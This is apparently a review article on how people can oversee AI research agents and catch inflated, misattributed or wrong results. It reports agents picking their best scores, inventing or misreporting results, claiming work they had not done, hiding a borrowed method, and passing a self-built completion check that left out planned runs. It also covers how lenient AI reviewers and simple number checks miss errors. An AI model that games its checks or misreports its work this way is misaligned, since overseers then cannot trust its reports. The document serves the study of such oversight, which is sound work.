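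$$\frac{1.54}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.77$$

points, while picking separately keeps the full 1.54. Each reported score is real, so anyone who looks for it in the logs will find it. Trial investigators name a primary endpoint in advance to prevent much the same thing.

By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times.

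Agents can also overstate a failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the agent's work and rejected both reports, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In one project, the agent had to design a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. After its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". The albumin reviewers made a similar mistake when they took the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety.

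Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to reach a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, instructed to double-check their work, caught all five.

GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its scores in Epoch AI's study, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the detector project, it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Epoch AI gave its agents a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues had a reviewer model criticise each draft, so unsupported claims were less likely to succeed. This explanation would fit the finding that models' estimates move towards what the user wants, but there were far too few runs to be sure.

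### When the numbers themselves are wrong

The figures in most of the spun medical abstracts were presumably right, but the authors selected and described them misleadingly. When agents report results, the figures themselves may also be wrong.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups and set the conditions that each had to meet. GPT-6 Astra then judged every submission against the agent's code and logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, many for several reasons:

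| Fault | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Misleading comparisons or conclusions, the category closest to spin, is one of the smaller categories, with 21 submissions. None of these came from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, the only agents with any papers that passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4.

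A single failed item failed a paper. Requiring only 90% of the items would have raised the three agents' totals to 13, 9 and 9, but the other six agents would still have had no passes. GPT-6 Astra was also judging its own work. *Beyond fabrication* describes a second check, in which a model from another company judged 30 submissions. This model ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rates.

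Few of the wrong numbers seem to be invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, human annotators traced 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a method. That value appears 24 times in its files, and the best match is a configuration setting.

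A number can also match the right log entry and still be wrong if the code calculated the wrong thing. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 27 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given public data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In 9 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In the other 18, it had to analyse the data and write up the results, and 17 of those finished.

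The researchers compared each results text with the execution log line by line, and nearly all of them matched. They judged the narrative summaries separately and found eight fully satisfactory, seven with minor problems and two with serious ones. In one of the two, a coding error had reversed the direction of a hazard ratio, and the summary reported without hedging that patients who started with better vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time. The log contained the same error, so comparing the summary with the log would not have caught it.

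A clinician rated the summaries by comparing them with the original published study, so a summary could lose marks for accurately describing an analysis whose results differed from the published ones. The ratings therefore do not measure how far the agent overstated its own results. The published analysis was also imperfect, since several of its variables violated the assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time.

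A correct result can also appear to contradict the published one. Five runs gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 for the effect of initial vision on the chance of reaching good vision, while the published figure was 1.434. The first is per letter on an eye chart and the second is per five letters, so the two closely agree ($1.075^5 \approx 1.44$). An overseer who compared only the two numbers would think the agent had greatly underestimated the effect.

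Human researchers also submit papers with unreliable numbers. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) found submissions to ICLR 2027, a major machine-learning conference, that contained notes telling the authors to replace simulated or predicted results with real measurements. Shah did not establish whether AI had written any of them.

### What AI reviewers catch

A model can spot a conclusion that goes further than the evidence supports. Kirgis and colleagues let the agents send their drafts to several AI reviewers, which raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The final AI review of the detector paper, for example, included the objection that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially the same criticism the human expert made.

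But the AI reviewers were more lenient than the experts. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright, and it mixed the most damaging problems with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims without redesigning the research. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on that tool alone, and found that reviews with access to the files behind a paper exposed three kinds of failure. Both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

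Tests on individual numbers give a clearer picture of accuracy. *Beyond fabrication* presents a program that uses no language model and works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell around the number.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten nearby values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583, and accepts the number only if it scores above a set minimum and beats them all.

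The third step guards against chance matches in files full of similar numbers. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program accepted (92%), but the program accepted only about a quarter of the results they checked. The annotators could also trace most of the numbers it did not accept, so failing this check is not evidence of an error.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the relevant passage and the three best-matching entries, confirmed more of the correct numbers than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many numbers that belonged to the wrong source. A simple search for the number anywhere in the files did even worse, accepting 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. One sensible arrangement is to let the program approve what it can, use a model to sort the rest, and have a person check the numbers that matter most.

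No published study seems to have tested whether confident wording raises an AI reviewer's score for a machine-learning paper when the results stay the same. The closest evidence is that the 22 models rated spun medical abstracts as slightly more rigorous than neutral ones, and that scores were barely lower even when the reviews quoted planted errors. Researchers could adapt the two-by-two test of numbers and prose to test this directly.

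### Weighing one result after another

An overseer also has to decide how much each new result should change an opinion. Igoe and colleagues tested this with 6,000 biological hypotheses, each accompanied by up to 16 related results. For some of the hypotheses, they revealed the results one at a time and asked for a new probability after each. They measured how far each result moved the model on a logarithmic scale, in units called decibans:

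$$w = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

A move from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or about 6 decibans. If a model judges evidence well, the odds that a hypothesis is true should be four times as high after such a move as after a result that barely changed the model's estimate. Igoe and colleagues summarised each model's performance as a slope, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means that the model overreacts.

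Every model overreacted, though all of them moved in the right direction on average. An untrained Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning first had a slope of 0.13. When it moved from 50% to 80%, the odds had really risen only by a factor of about $4^{0.13} \approx 1.2$, so it should have moved to about 55%. The best trained version of that model had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two.

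Claude Opus 5 also misjudged which results mattered in data on how drugs affect cancer cells. It gave more weight to broad summaries across the genome than to specific measurements that biologists considered more relevant. A model that does this might give more weight to a benchmark average than to the one experiment that tests an agent's claim, though nobody has checked this on research reports.

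The models were also weak at deciding what to check. When asked to pick the most informative experiment to check first, the best prompted model reduced the uncertainty by 0.062 bits, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. (A hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true carries 1 bit of uncertainty.) A trained model combined with a program that calculated the expected benefit of each experiment reduced it by 0.155 bits. An overseer who can rerun only a few experiments should therefore probably not leave the choice entirely to a prompted model.

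All the evidence in this test was in short structured entries, and Igoe and colleagues leave free text to future work.

### How far the medical results carry over

Models were most easily swayed when they had no clear rule for turning the evidence into an answer. This main weakness probably carries over to the oversight of automated research, where "Is this a useful new method?" is that kind of question. The 3.38-point shift can't be applied there, because it came from older models reading cancer abstracts and nobody has measured the equivalent for machine-learning reports.

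The format of machine-learning reports may make the problem worse. A trial report usually gives a confidence interval for its primary endpoint, so a reader who distrusts the wording can check it against the interval. A machine-learning report may compare dozens of scores, some from a single run. One AI reviewer criticized an agent's results because they "hinge on n=1 cells". A single run does not show how much a score varies by chance, so even a model that ignores the prose cannot tell whether a small gain is real.

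Access to code and logs can help an overseer. The models in the medical experiments had only an abstract, while GPT-6 Astra could compare each of the 135 submissions with the agent's files. But an overseer with access might not use it. In the test by Singha Roy and colleagues, research agents opened only a small share of the documents they cited.

Spin may also be harder to detect in papers written by AI agents. Spun abstracts often sound promotional, which may help models detect them. The agent-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were so dense and hedged that one expert struggled to tell what the agent had done, yet they still overstated their conclusions. A reviewer that looks for promotional language could easily miss such overstatement. If the same model writes and reviews a paper, it may also overlook the same problems both times.

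### What an overseer can demand

No single check catches everything. The table below assumes that the agent has kept its code and results files.

| Fault | Is the number in the files? | Does the same code reproduce it? | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never ran the experiment | Usually not | No | Looking for the source file |
| The number belongs to another experiment | Yes | Yes, for the other experiment | Tracing the number to a particular run |
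| The agent reported the best of many runs | Yes | Yes, with the same random settings | The record of all runs |
| The code calculates the wrong thing | Yes | Yes | Comparing the code with the plan |
| The conclusion goes beyond the experiments | Yes | Yes | Comparing the claim with what the agent tested |

The overseer should ask for the raw results of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and for a link from each reported number to the run that produced it. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers. It also describes a review standard under which reviewers check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw output. Corrections should leave the original records intact. In a case described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents repaired a faulty pipeline, replayed every record and withdrew an earlier claim, but kept the old records so that others could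 audit the change.

The number of attempts also matters. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have agents write a paper. Three failed, and the fourth passed human and AI review at a venue for AI-written research. Someone who saw only the accepted paper would greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

Logs can also show when a model has borrowed an idea. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial copy of the human method, which it had probably learned in training. It did not mention the method in its write-up, but the logs show that it had searched the code for the method's name.

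**Prespecified measures.** Before the first experiment, the plan should name the main measure, the comparison method, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. Requiring the average of all runs would have removed most of the benefit of selecting good scores. But a requirement alone won't be enough, because Lee and colleagues asked for specific records, in some cases including a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, and 128 of the 135 submissions still had inadequate files or records.

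Someone also has to compare the work with the plan. In one of Lee and colleagues' projects, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four sets of conditions at two sizes but left the smaller size out of the list of experiments to run. It built its completion check from the same list, so the check passed when all 41 listed runs were finished, even though four planned runs were missing. In the eye study, the researchers told the agent in their plan to leave the number of injections out of a statistical model and explained why. The agent often included it anyway, and in four of those runs the main hazard ratio came out between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43.

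Rerunning code with the same random settings shows only that it produces the reported number, so new random settings are needed to show whether the result was lucky. Rerunning an experiment can take as long as the original, while checking files is relatively quick. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours in total to produce their papers, and the judge took 63 hours to grade them.

An overseer can therefore have every file checked, rerun the result that matters most, and choose a few others at random after the agent has submitted its report. If 10% of the results would fail a rerun, the chance of finding at least one among 10 random choices is

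$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

and it takes 22 choices to reach 90%.

Writing the analysis code again from the plan can also catch errors, but the second version should come from a person or a different model. In the eye study, six separate runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 mishandled the same cut-off and left out the same 184 of 5,978 eyes, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation.
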